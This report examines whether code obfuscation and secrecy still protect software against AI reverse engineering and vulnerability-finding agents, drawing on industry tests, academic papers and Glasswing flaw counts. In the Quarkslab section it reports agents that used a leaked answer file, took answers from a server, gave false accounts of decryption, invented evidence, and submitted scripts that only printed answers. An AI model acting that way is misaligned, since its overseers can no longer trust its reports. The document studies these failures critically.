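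The researchers then retested six of the disguises that the model had beaten, at their most aggressive settings, and the model beat all six again. In the worst case, the cost rose from $1.47 to $6.60, about 15 times the cost of solving the undisguised program. A thief who wants the secret in one program would pay only $6.60, but the increase matters to Elastic, which sells security software and has to analyse malicious programs in bulk. At those prices, analysing 10,000 programs would cost $4,300 without the disguise and $66,000 with it.

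Models can also help to write disguises. During the same one-week project, the researchers used Opus 4.6 to develop three new disguises, improving each by watching how another copy of the model attacked it. All three final versions defeated the model. One run reached its $10 limit after 56 minutes, although the program takes only about 55 milliseconds to run. Elastic Security Labs called this a short-term advantage that will weaken once agents can run the programs they study. The researchers doubted that another of the disguises would last five minutes against a skilled human.

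### Quarkslab's trial

In an August 2026 report, the French security company Quarkslab, which develops obfuscation tools, describes asking Claude Code to recover text strings hidden in a series of increasingly protected programs. Quarkslab let the agents run code. Most sessions used Opus 4.6, and later ones used Opus 5. The company began the work after a customer declared that obfuscation was finished as a protection and showed how a model had recovered hidden text from one of the customer's own obfuscated programs.

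Recovering strings from protected code took about 45 minutes on average. Quarkslab therefore set an 80-minute limit and counted the defence as successful if the agent ran out of time, gave up or settled on a wrong answer. It published no success rates.

With every model Quarkslab tried, the agents found the part of the program that decoded the strings, ran it separately, and read the result, never undoing the obfuscation themselves.

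The experiment also went wrong because somebody had left the list of correct strings in one of the agent's folders. The agent found it, returned the right answers and gave a fluent account of a decryption it had never performed. In a follow-up test with a phone app, the agent stopped analysing the app and took the answer from the server, which was running on the same computer as the agent.

Agents also settled on an explanation early and seldom reconsidered it. In several sessions they mistook the program's defences against inspection for signs of spyware, and sometimes invented evidence to support this. One agent searched for code written for a 1990s processor because a file name contained "sh2", which was Quarkslab's abbreviation for the second version of its string hider.

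Finally, several of the scripts that agents submitted were described as emulating the program but only printed the answer. Some of these agents had worked out the answer another way, while others had done no real analysis. Quarkslab doesn't say how many recoveries were genuine, so the 45-minute average is hard to interpret.

Quarkslab concludes that AI hasn't really broken obfuscation, because no agent ever removed it. That standard is generous, since an attacker who has the strings doesn't need to remove the obfuscation. Quarkslab concedes at the start of its report that a program containing everything needed to produce its own secrets can't keep them from a determined attacker. It describes obfuscation as a "cost multiplier" and thinks AI mainly changes throughput, because agents can work in parallel and overnight.

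### Hiding a flaw from someone who searches for it

An owner who wants to hide a flaw needs the attacker to look at the code and miss it. JavaScript programs often reach users as source code, so an attacker may not have to analyze a binary. Tian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection*, tested whether JavaScript code can be changed so that language models miss its flaws. They used 40 real applications averaging about 37,000 lines, each with one known flaw that became public only after the tested models were released.

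The researchers built AntiAgent, a system that rewrites a program so that agents misjudge it, without changing what the program does. They found the rewriting rules by repeatedly changing other programs and keeping the changes that made an agent miss a known flaw. The table gives the share of the 40 flaws that four agents found, along with results for a conventional obfuscator.

| Agent and model | Original | Conventional obfuscator | AntiAgent | Attacker's cost with AntiAgent |
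|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code, Opus 5.5 | 100% | 52.5% | 45% | 2.4 times |
| OpenAnt, GPT-6.1 Sol | 87.5% | 47.5% | 35% | 2.7 times |
| ZCode, GLM-5.3 | 70% | 52.5% | 27.5% | 2.0 times |
| Codex, GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.5% | 50% | 30% | 1.2 times |

The added expense and time would hardly deter anyone. Rewriting the programs raised Claude Code's cost from about $0.86 to $2.05 per program, and its total time for all 40 from 98 minutes to 196. The missed flaws and false alarms matter more. About half of the flaws Claude Code reported in the rewritten programs were false alarms, compared with 22 percent in the originals.

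The rewritten programs took 11 percent longer to run and passed all 10,062 of their developers' tests. The conventional obfuscator caused about 12 percent of those tests to fail and more than doubled the running time.

All 40 flaws remained exploitable after the rewriting. AntiAgent therefore hides them from honest reviewers as well as attackers, and a dishonest programmer could use it to conceal a flaw. Tian and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to release the system only to people whose intended use they have reviewed.

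Some of the protection also depends on attackers not knowing the method. When the researchers described the types of rewriting to Codex and removed comments and unused code, its detection rate rose from 30 percent to 42.5 percent, still below the original 62.5 percent.

Rewriting code in ways that imitate ordinary programming may be harder for models to untangle than artificial obfuscation. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) uses changes based on how real programmers rewrite code. In one case, an agent's success rate fell from 63.3 percent to 20 percent. When the researchers told Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol which change they had made, it regained 25.9 percentage points on artificial obfuscation but only 3.5 on natural rewriting.

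Owners can also leave the real flaws visible and add false ones around them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, found in a sample of runs that checking a suspected flaw cost an agent 11 times as much as suspecting it. They therefore added five harmless decoys to each of their test programs, which came from 33 open-source projects. A decoy looks like a flaw but can be triggered only under a condition that no input can satisfy, and only the owner has the secret numbers that make this easy to prove. With three hours per run, five Chinese models found 39 to 60 percent fewer real flaws than they did without the decoys.

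Even when the researchers warned one of the models about decoys, it found 37 percent fewer real flaws than when it got the same warning but there were no decoys. Using decoys comes closer to Kerckhoffs's principle than most obfuscation does, because the owner can announce the method and keep only the numbers secret. But decoys work by using up a limited search budget, so an attacker who can search for longer may still find the real flaws. Zhang and colleagues also point out that ordinary obfuscation preserves a program's behaviour, so an agent can still check for suspected flaws by running the program.

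### Detection rules on customers' machines

Security companies also have reason to keep their detection rules secret. Many businesses install endpoint protection, software that watches each computer for signs of an intrusion, and an intruder who can read its rules can choose methods that they don't catch. But the software needs at least some of the rules on the customer's machine to make decisions immediately, so its maker may encrypt or disguise them.

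Elze (2026), in *The Defensive Stack is Exposed*, reports that the security-testing firm TrustedSec examined five such products using language models. Work that used to take skilled reverse engineers weeks took days, although people still had to check the results. Elze argues that the rules were safe mainly because analysing them took so long, which the paper calls "temporary friction". Getting hold of the products was less difficult, because copies turn up in customer trials and on university download sites.

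The article names no products and gives no measurements, and TrustedSec is paid to test defences like these. Elze concedes that the makers can use the same models and have the advantage of the source code. But a fix may take weeks or months to be tested and reach every customer, while an attacker can use a discovery within days.

Attackers can also learn what a product misses without reading its rules. Sophos found a laboratory where a criminal group repeatedly tested malware against three endpoint products, with AI playing a limited part. Swire's model predicts that attackers can learn the weaknesses of any defence they can probe repeatedly.

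### How long a disguise lasts

The best evidence of a trend comes from Promon, a Norwegian company that sells protection for phone apps. In *Deconstructing Obfuscation*, its researchers Tkachenko, Suskevic and Adolphi (2025) gave the leading models of March 2025 one small function obfuscated in several ways. Some models undid a single technique without help, but every model failed when the researchers combined three.

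A year later Promon tested ten models, most of them newer, on 200 short programs with the same three techniques combined. The best models rebuilt 20 to 36 percent of the programs compiled for x86, the type of processor in most desktop computers. On ARM, the type in phones, the ten models averaged 8.5 percent, which Promon attributes to a shortage of ARM code in the training data. But Claude Opus 4.5 rebuilt 24 percent on ARM, and 50 percent when given the output of a free decompiler instead of raw machine instructions.

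The tests differ too much to give a rate of change, but they suggest that a given disguise gets weaker as models improve. They probably also understate the problem, because the models in the second test had only text to work from. The abstract of a 2026 Recon conference talk, *Deobfuscation in the Age of Agentic Reverse Engineering*, argues that the important advance is that models can now coordinate the whole job, running the analysis tools, writing small programs and trying again, even without understanding disguised code perfectly. One of the speakers, Tim Blazytko, is also chief scientist at Emproof, which sells software protection.

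Most of these sources have a commercial interest in the question, and their conclusions tend to suit it. Promon and Quarkslab sell protection and find that it still works, while TrustedSec, which tests defences, finds them exposed. The academic teams were evaluating defences they had invented. Results that go against a source's interest are therefore more convincing, such as Promon's 36 percent and Quarkslab's admission that agents got around every protection.

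Disguising code still delays attackers. For a secret inside a small program, the delay is between a few minutes and a few hours of an agent's work, and heavy combinations of disguises stopped Opus 4.6 within Elastic's budget. That model is now several versions old. Owners can issue new disguises, which have also become easy to make, but attackers can keep an old copy and try again with each new model. A new disguise therefore protects the Cubby's formula only if the makers also change the formula on every locker.

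Flaw-hiding has held up better so far, since AntiAgent more than halved the number of flaws found, even by agents using Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. But for these 40 programs, the owners could have found the known flaw for less than it cost to hide it. Disguising a program with AntiAgent cost $1.94 on average, while Claude Code found the known flaw in every original program for about $0.86 each. Someone would still have had to weed out the false reports and write the fixes, and the search may have missed other flaws.

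## Whether the capability reaches people without a state's resources

A criminal could afford many of the prices in these tests. For example, Mythos Preview's Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each. But Anthropic's own researchers ran that test, using a model that wasn't available to the public. If only people like them can get exploits at that price, secret software is safer than the price suggests.

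### What a state has besides exploits

Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants to secretly look through one diplomat's parcels for a year, and the diplomat's building has a Cubby. The service has to find a flaw in the locker and build an exploit for it. Then it has to reach the locker, either by sending someone into the lobby or by getting into the network the locker uses. To work over the network, it also has to run infrastructure, such as servers that nobody can trace back to it. To stay hidden, it has to leave the parcels looking untouched and the locker's records looking normal. It also needs the patience to pay staff for months of work on one diplomat, perhaps without learning anything.

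The NSA had all of this when it reportedly used ETERNALBLUE for five years. Knowing about a flaw in Windows was only the beginning.

A parcel thief needs much less, because the thief only has to open the locker once, in a lobby anyone can enter, and doesn't mind if the company finds out the next morning. So AI can make the Cubby's secrecy useless against thieves just by making flaws easy to find and exploit. A small group that wanted to spy on the diplomat would still have to do everything else that spying requires.

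Published tests mostly cover finding flaws and building exploits. AISI's simulated networks go a little further, but they test little of gaining access or staying hidden, because the model starts inside an undefended network. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, one of these networks, whereas a spy has to keep an operation going for months. The tests also don't measure whether a small group could keep untraceable servers running for that long.

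### Novices and experts with the same binaries

To find out whether a model makes up for missing skill, researchers have to watch people use one. Basque, Doria and colleagues did this for reverse engineering in *Decompiling the Synergy*, a paper for the NDSS security conference in February 2026.

They first surveyed 153 people who had used language models for the work. Of these, 43 percent were students and 41 percent had more than three years' experience. About a third used models often or always. Models were occasionally beneficial according to 68 percent of respondents, highly advantageous according to 25 percent, and unhelpful according to 7 percent.

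The experiment involved 48 of these people, 24 who described themselves as experts and 24 as novices. Each got two small programs as binaries and had to explain in writing how an attacker could read hidden text. One program imitated a server that takes remote commands, and the other was an encrypted file manager. Each program had 26 functions, fewer than 500 lines of code and some realistic security mistakes. The researchers randomly picked one of the two programs on which each participant could use a language model. The model could summarise a function, suggest names, look for vulnerabilities or answer questions. Nobody was allowed to run the programs. The researchers recorded 109 hours of work and 1,517 requests to the models.

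Two graders scored each explanation out of eight, and Basque and colleagues divided the score by the minutes spent. Novices earned 0.04 points a minute without a model and 0.07 with one, an increase of about 98 percent before rounding. With a model, the novices' rate no longer differed significantly from the experts' rate, which hardly improved.

The size of the novices' gain is a little uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, Basque and colleagues give the novices' rate without a model as 0.06, which would make the gain much smaller. But that figure probably covers sessions both with and without a model, because the average scores they give with it match the averages for all sessions.

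The novices also had some experience, averaging two years compared with six for the experts, and the researchers had recruited people who had already tried language models for this kind of work. The experiment therefore shows how a model affects the work of a junior reverse engineer. A thief who has never analyzed a binary might gain more from a model, or might not know what to ask it.

Part of the gain may have come from recognising code that was never secret. Both programs contained published algorithms, such as standard encryption and compression methods, and participants got a point for identifying each one. These made up three of the eight points for one program and two of the eight for the other. Models correctly named functions containing well-known algorithms 85 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for people. On the other functions, models scored 57 percent and people 65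 percent, which isn't a significant difference.

Experts showed the same pattern. With a model, they spent less than half as long on four functions that contained well-known algorithms as they did without one, but more than three times as long on two functions with custom code. This is encouraging for the Cubby's makers, since custom code is the part of a product that secrecy protects.

The feature that looked for vulnerabilities was the most harmful. Three participants reported a nonexistent memory flaw because the model had suggested it, and they spent at least three times the average time on the functions involved. People who used the feature more also tended to understand the program less, although some may have turned to it because they were already stuck.

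People make mistakes without models too. Of the 96 explanations, 20 contained a misunderstanding, and half of those came from sessions without a model. The researchers say in a summary published by EURECOM, a French graduate school where one of them works, that the models' suggestions caused false leads in about 20 percent of sessions, but their count doesn't support this.

Participants who had a model also ended up with many more names and comments in the code, but only those that people had written themselves correlated with better understanding. Basque and colleagues suspect that choosing a name forces an analyst to decide what a function does. One of the experts worried that novices would "reverse a lot of programs without actually understanding what's going on". This is a good reason not to train analysts with models, but a thief who gets a working exploit may not care about understanding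 the program.

The researchers compare their experts with the experienced programmers in a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Those programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. In both cases, the time people spent checking and correcting the model cancelled out the time they saved elsewhere.

All of these results come from old models. Basque and colleagues ran the experiment in 2024 and 2025, and participants chose among GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Pro. Models have improved quickly since then. Carlini and colleagues had Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, try several hundred times to turn flaws it had found in Firefox into exploits, and it succeeded twice. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, that model succeeded 181 times.

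The newer tools also include agents that can run a program to check their own leads, as Veritas did. In the experiment, a model could only comment on code that a person showed it, so a false lead wasted that person's time. The finding that experts gain little is therefore probably out of date. If experts now gain more than novices, the gap between them could widen again while both become more dangerous.

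The people who gain most may be experts in something other than hacking. Schneier on Security suggests that an attacker who knows industrial control systems or banking software well could use Mythos to probe systems that Anthropic's own engineers don't know enough to examine. The experts in the experiment already had the hacking skills that the model offered, whereas a disgruntled engineer at a water plant could get those skills from the model and add knowledge of the plant that it lacks.

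### A reporter and some engineers

Some people with even less training also report success. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026) describes finding a flaw in six hours with two freely available models. Otto is a reporter for the security news site CyberScoop and claims to be better with words than code. The flaw was in an add-on for the website software WordPress that more than 40,000 sites had installed. It was a well-known type that lets an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making unwanted changes. An outside organisation confirmed the flaw within 24 hours of getting Otto's report.

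Otto seems to have started with little expert help. One of the models, Google's Gemini Flash 3.8, suggested what kind of plugin to examine and what to search for in its code. Otto didn't know what the search term meant and treated such words "like directions on a map". Specialists later confirmed the result. But Otto reports on security for a living, which brings advantages over most novices, such as knowing that plugins like this get attacked and that organisations exist to check reports.

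The code wasn't secret, either. Otto installed the plugin and opened its source files in an ordinary code editor. The case is good evidence that a novice can find a flaw in published code, but it doesn't show whether a novice could find one in a binary.

Otto thinks thousands of other people must be discovering that they can do the same. That may be true, but one success can't show how often novices succeed, and those who find nothing after six hours are unlikely to write an article about it.

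Carlini and colleagues report that some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look overnight for flaws that would let an attacker run programs on somebody else's machine. By morning, the model had found a flaw and built a complete, working exploit for it. Building the exploit used to be the step that required the rarest skills.

Carlini and colleagues report this in one sentence and don't say how many engineers tried or how often they had no result in the morning. The engineers were also unusual novices, because they worked with computers professionally, had some of the world's best vulnerability researchers as colleagues, and could use a model that almost nobody else had.

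### From a restricted model to a free download

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected companies and open-source developers access to Mythos Preview, so that they could fix important software before similar models became widely available. How much time this gave them depends on which part of an attack one measures.

Open-weight models took about four months to catch up with Mythos Preview at finding software flaws, at least on one test. The test, CyberGym, has 1,507 tasks based on known vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent in April, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which scored 84.5 percent.

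Z.ai was worried enough to hold back the model's parameters, or weights, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners could use the model during that time. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people changed or used the weights once they were public.

The two companies each ran CyberGym with their own set-up, so GLM-5.3's lead of 1.4 points means very little. The benchmark may also be too easy to separate the best models. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's description of the model, also gives results on tests of building exploits, where the best closed models are well ahead. The table compares GLM-5.3 with its predecessor and two closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

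| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (progress towards an exploit) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (exploit tasks solved in six hours, out of 869) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, so a respectable score doesn't always mean that a model can produce exploits. The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model scored 32 percent on ExploitBench without completing an exploit for any of the benchmark's 41 flaws, all of which are in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.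 The most capable models completed 20 exploits on average, with their safeguards switched off for the test. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the exploits.

Kimi K3 did better at moving through a network. It completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, only about three months after Mythos Preview did so in three of ten. By August, four publicly released closed models had also completed it. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gives it access to the network and directs it to attack.

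AISI estimates that the best open-weight models of spring and early summer 2026 were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The Ptaceks had expected a lag of about nine months. The shorter end of AISI's range comes from brief tasks and the longer end from simulated networks. AISI warns that the estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview's unusually large jump.

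Open models are also cheap to use. AISI calculates that, at advertised prices, a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far as the others. The open models' safeguards barely hindered the tests, though V4-Pro occasionally and inconsistently refused tasks, usually ones that involved reverse engineering. People with a model's weights can often remove its refusals altogether by training it further.

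These results don't support the view in Schneier on Security that open models, including those that run on people's own computers, have already caught up. The best open models don't fit on a home computer. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which would take up about 750 gigabytes at one byte each. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the download page for a later model, lists 2.8 trillion. A criminal would have to rent servers for such a model or pay a company that already runs it. This doesn't require a state's budget, but the supplier might notice what the criminal is doing.

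Moonshot tried to make that later model less useful to attackers by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that on the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 percent. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent, so the released version kept about five-sixths of the improvement.

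The effect of the cuts may be even less certain than it looks. Those three percentages, and the 85.7 percent that Moonshot measured for V4.1-Flash, a rival model from DeepSeek, all correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 21. If the test had 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer after the cuts. An attacker who wanted a slightly better model could have used V4.1-Flash, which is also open.

Much of the ability survived Moonshot's cuts, as one would expect. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training across hundreds of kinds of work, including a great deal of programming. Carlini and colleagues say Anthropic never specifically trained Mythos Preview to hack either, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Schneier argues that nobody can build a model that finds and repairs flaws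 but can't exploit them, because both jobs take the same knowledge. The cuts removed some knowledge that is mainly useful for attacks but left most of what the two jobs share.

Restricting a model therefore delays the spread of the capability by months. Browser makers can find a flaw and send out a fix within weeks, so they can fix many flaws in that time. The delay helps a hospital much less if nobody is going to update its infusion pumps.

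### More skill or more attacks

On 22 June 2026, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) jointly warned that they expected AI to transform both attack and defence within months. In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), they wrote that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors" and shortens the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it.

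The agencies urged organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install patches faster, deal with products that no longer get updates, restrict who can log in and rehearse for break-ins. They admitted that none of this was new. Disconnecting a system makes it harder to reach, even if it becomes easy to understand. The agencies didn't list secrecy among their recommendations.

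The statement contains no data. The agencies see attacks that never become public, so their opinion deserves some weight, but outsiders can't check its basis. The agencies also did not claim that small groups can now do what states do. Even with lower barriers, criminals could find flaws easily and still get caught because they're careless about hiding.

When Schneier used the warning to argue that ability no longer depends on skill, a reader posting as "Impossibly Stupid" strongly disagreed, arguing that the problem was scale. Since the late 1990s, people have connected enormous numbers of poorly managed devices to the internet, and an attacker who takes over enough of them can overwhelm a target with traffic. The reader thought it made little difference whether that attacker was an expert, a script kiddie or an AI, and wanted organisations to block connections they don't need, such as traffic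 from countries where they do no business, instead of buying AI defences.

This objection is partly right. Otto's flaw was of a familiar type, and a trained tester with six hours to spare might well have found it. The model helped by letting one more person look for it. The agencies' advice also fits this view, since most of it would have helped as much before language models.

But scale doesn't explain why novices in the NDSS experiment understood programs faster with a model, since each person worked on the same two small programs. It doesn't explain the Anthropic engineers' exploit either, unless the engineers could have written it themselves.

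The difference matters to the Cubby's makers. If AI mostly increases the number of familiar attacks, the new attackers will try default passwords and published flaws, and a locker with neither is about as safe as before. If AI also helps tinkerers read binaries they couldn't read before, they could find the missing length check.

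## What large searches of open and closed software have found

One premise of the case against secrecy is that private code still has more flaws than published code, because fewer people have looked at it. In 2026, software companies used language models to search both kinds of code and found tens of thousands of flaws. But nobody counted the flaws in private and published code the same way, so the premise is still hard to check.

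### Project Glasswing

The best documented of these searches is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shared its restricted model, Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). They included companies in power, water, healthcare and hardware, which the first group hardly covered.

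The partners searched their own software, much of it private. Anthropic searched open-source projects and hired six security firms to check what its models found. Outsiders can follow only the open-source search, through a public dashboard from Anthropic (2026). The table compares the dashboard's November totals with the May totals in eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026). Maintainers are the people, often volunteers, who look after an open-source project.

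| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

A candidate is any unchecked crash or suspected flaw that a model produced. By November the security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and judged 94.2 percent of them real. That rate may not hold for the other 83 percent, because Anthropic prioritizes the candidates that look most serious for review. The rate also includes flaws already reported by others and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix. 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for this.

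Only 12 percent of the reported flaws had a fix by November. The share was even lower in the spring, when Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called it "weird" that almost nothing had been patched and complained that Anthropic was asking people to take its data on trust. Anthropic explained in its update *Project Glasswing* (2026) that maintainers hadn't had much time yet, that some fix flaws without announcing it, and that many were overloaded, with some asking Anthropic to slow down.

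VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from a company that sells vulnerability data, counts only 217 fixes. According to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. Anthropic's ledger, a separate list of individual findings, marks 217 of these as fixed.

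VulnCheck also seems to misread the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as flaws that someone else found first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to describe the same flaw as another of Anthropic's own findings. Only findings in the ledger can get that label, so more than a fifth of its 7,349 findings were repeats.

### How serious the flaws are

In April, Anthropic supported its severity ratings with the check of 198 reports, in which contractors' ratings matched the model's exactly 89 percent of the time. Carlini and colleagues add that 98 percent of the ratings were within one level, on a scale of low, medium, high and critical. Agreement was lower in a larger sample. By late May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They agreed that 1,094 (62 percent) were that serious, judged another 493 to be real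 but milder, and rejected 165.

Maintainers judged the findings even more harshly. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at findings that both the model and the maintainers had rated. The model put 91.5 percent of them in the top two severity levels, compared with 51.3 percent for the maintainers. Maintainers may know more about whether an attacker can reach the faulty code.

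Cornelißen recounts that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, spent hours checking five supposedly confirmed findings and were left with one low-severity flaw. According to VulnCheck, of 34 later reports from Anthropic's scanning service, the maintainers rejected 19, accepted six as low-severity and had yet to assess the other nine. One project isn't a fair sample, but maintainers who get reports like these have to spend as long checking the bad ones as the good ones.

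### A flaw that survived 27 years of review

Flaws can remain for decades even in published code that experts read closely. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an open-source operating system that has a reputation for security and is used to run firewalls. The flaw let an outsider crash a machine just by connecting to it.

The flaw was in code that tracks which pieces of a transmission have arrived. The code compared pairs of numbers in a way that fails when they are extremely far apart. Genuine traffic never produces such numbers, so the mistake did no harm on its own. But a missing check elsewhere let an outsider supply them, and the program could then do something that should have been impossible.

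Carlini and colleagues ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. The search also produced several dozen other findings, so the average cost per finding was at most several hundred dollars.

Niels Provos wrote the code in 1998. In *The day after the zero-days*, Provos (2026) recalls having "reviewed the code, committed it, and forgotten about it", and regards the 27 years the flaw went unnoticed as useful evidence of what careful human review misses. Provos later found the flaw again with cheaper Anthropic models and with GLM 5.1, an open-weight model, using free software that leads agents through the search in fixed stages, and concludes that finding flaws depends on organising the work well rather than on having the best model. This search was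 easier in one respect, because Provos already knew that the code contained a flaw.

Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, an open-source program for processing video. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the flaw.

Neither case shows that publishing code is useless, because nobody knows how many other flaws outside readers have removed from OpenBSD since 1998. Anderson's model predicts that some rare flaws will survive long testing. But an owner can't assume that code is free of flaws just because experts have been able to read it for decades.

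### What owners found in private code

Nobody has published comparable detail about private code, only totals that the owners chose to share. After a month, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical.

Anthropic reported a much higher total in October. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scanning of open-source projects found another 5,500 between April and October. By then, reviewers had rated more than 33,000 of these as high or critical.

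The partners' count of 129,000 flaws is about 23 times Anthropic's 5,500, but that ratio doesn't measure how much worse private code is. The partners' engineers could confirm flaws in code they knew, while Anthropic relied on six outside firms, which had reviewed only about a sixth of its candidate flaws in open-source code by November. The partners also scanned open-source software they rely on, so not all of the 129,000 flaws were in private code. And Anthropic hasn't published how many lines of code either search covered, so readers can't compare flaws per line. A thousand flaws would be far worse in a parcel locker's software than in Windows, which has much more code.

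The 129,000 figure comes from a survey that only some partners answered. Anthropic expects the true total to be at least five times higher, but that is an extrapolation, and partners with impressive results may have been more willing to reply.

### Monthly patch counts

Regular patch releases are another source of numbers. Microsoft issues most of its fixes on one day each month. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026*, an article from the security company ESET, gives the following totals of fixed flaws for 2026:

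| April | May | June | July |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 169 | 118 | 571 | 622 |

Only 208 of the flaws in the June total were Microsoft's own. The rest were presumably in components that other people wrote and Microsoft includes in its products. Published totals for the same month can therefore differ widely, depending on whether they include these flaws. Even 208 is higher than the full totals for April and May, so differences in counting don't explain the June rise on their own. The totals don't show how many of the flaws AI found.

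Other sellers of closed software have also been fixing many flaws. According to Anthropic's May update, Palo Alto Networks, which makes firewalls, put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. In November, Atlassian, which sells software for managing office work, announced fixes for 318 flaws in a single bulletin, according to *Overview of interesting vulnerabilities*, a digest from the Czech academic network CESNET.

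But browsers with largely public code have had similar totals. CESNET's digest lists 204 fixes for Google's Chrome, and Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. A large total is normal for any big program recently searched with a good model.

### Why the counts mislead

People report more flaws when they search harder, even if the software hasn't changed, so the almost fivefold rise in Microsoft's count between May and June doesn't mean its code got that much worse. In November, Schneier (2026) endorsed a social media comment in *AI Vulnerability Finding* that 3 percent of all critical flaws ever recorded had turned up in the previous month. A reader replied that the flaws had probably been there all along and that people were now fixing them faster than ever.

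Owners also search with the source code, which attackers don't have. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the Cubby's makers find 50 flaws this way and an attacker working from the binary could have found only five. The company's count would then overstate the danger tenfold. Lee and colleagues found 39 new Windows flaws from binaries alone, which shows that outsiders can find some flaws that owners miss, but nobody has measured what share of the flaws on an owner's list outsiders could find.

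The opposite error, treating a lack of reported flaws as a sign of security, is worse, because a manufacturer that has never searched its code has no flaws to report. Large companies can also fix flaws without announcing it, and Cornelißen points out that Anthropic's open-source figures don't include such repairs. The products that most worry critics of secrecy, such as old medical devices from small firms, are the least likely to appear in any count.

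Attackers may exploit only a few of the flaws that a search finds. VulnCheck has credited Anthropic with 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and knows of attackers using only two of them. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. It could also mean that maintainers fixed the flaws in time, or that attackers haven't exploited them yet.

### What a fair comparison would need

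A fair test would pair open and closed programs of similar purpose, size, age and popularity. Researchers would run the same model on both programs with the same budget and access to the source code, since the aim is to compare the condition of the code. Reviewers who didn't know which program was open would judge every finding. The researchers would publish all the results, including searches that found nothing, and report flaws per line of code at each level of severity. They would then repeat the test using only binaries to measure how many of the closed programs' flaws an outsider could find.

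They would also have to estimate how many flaws every search missed. Biologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If one search finds *a* flaws, an independent search finds *b*, and *m* flaws appear on both lists, then the total is roughly

*N* ≈ *a* × *b* / *m*.

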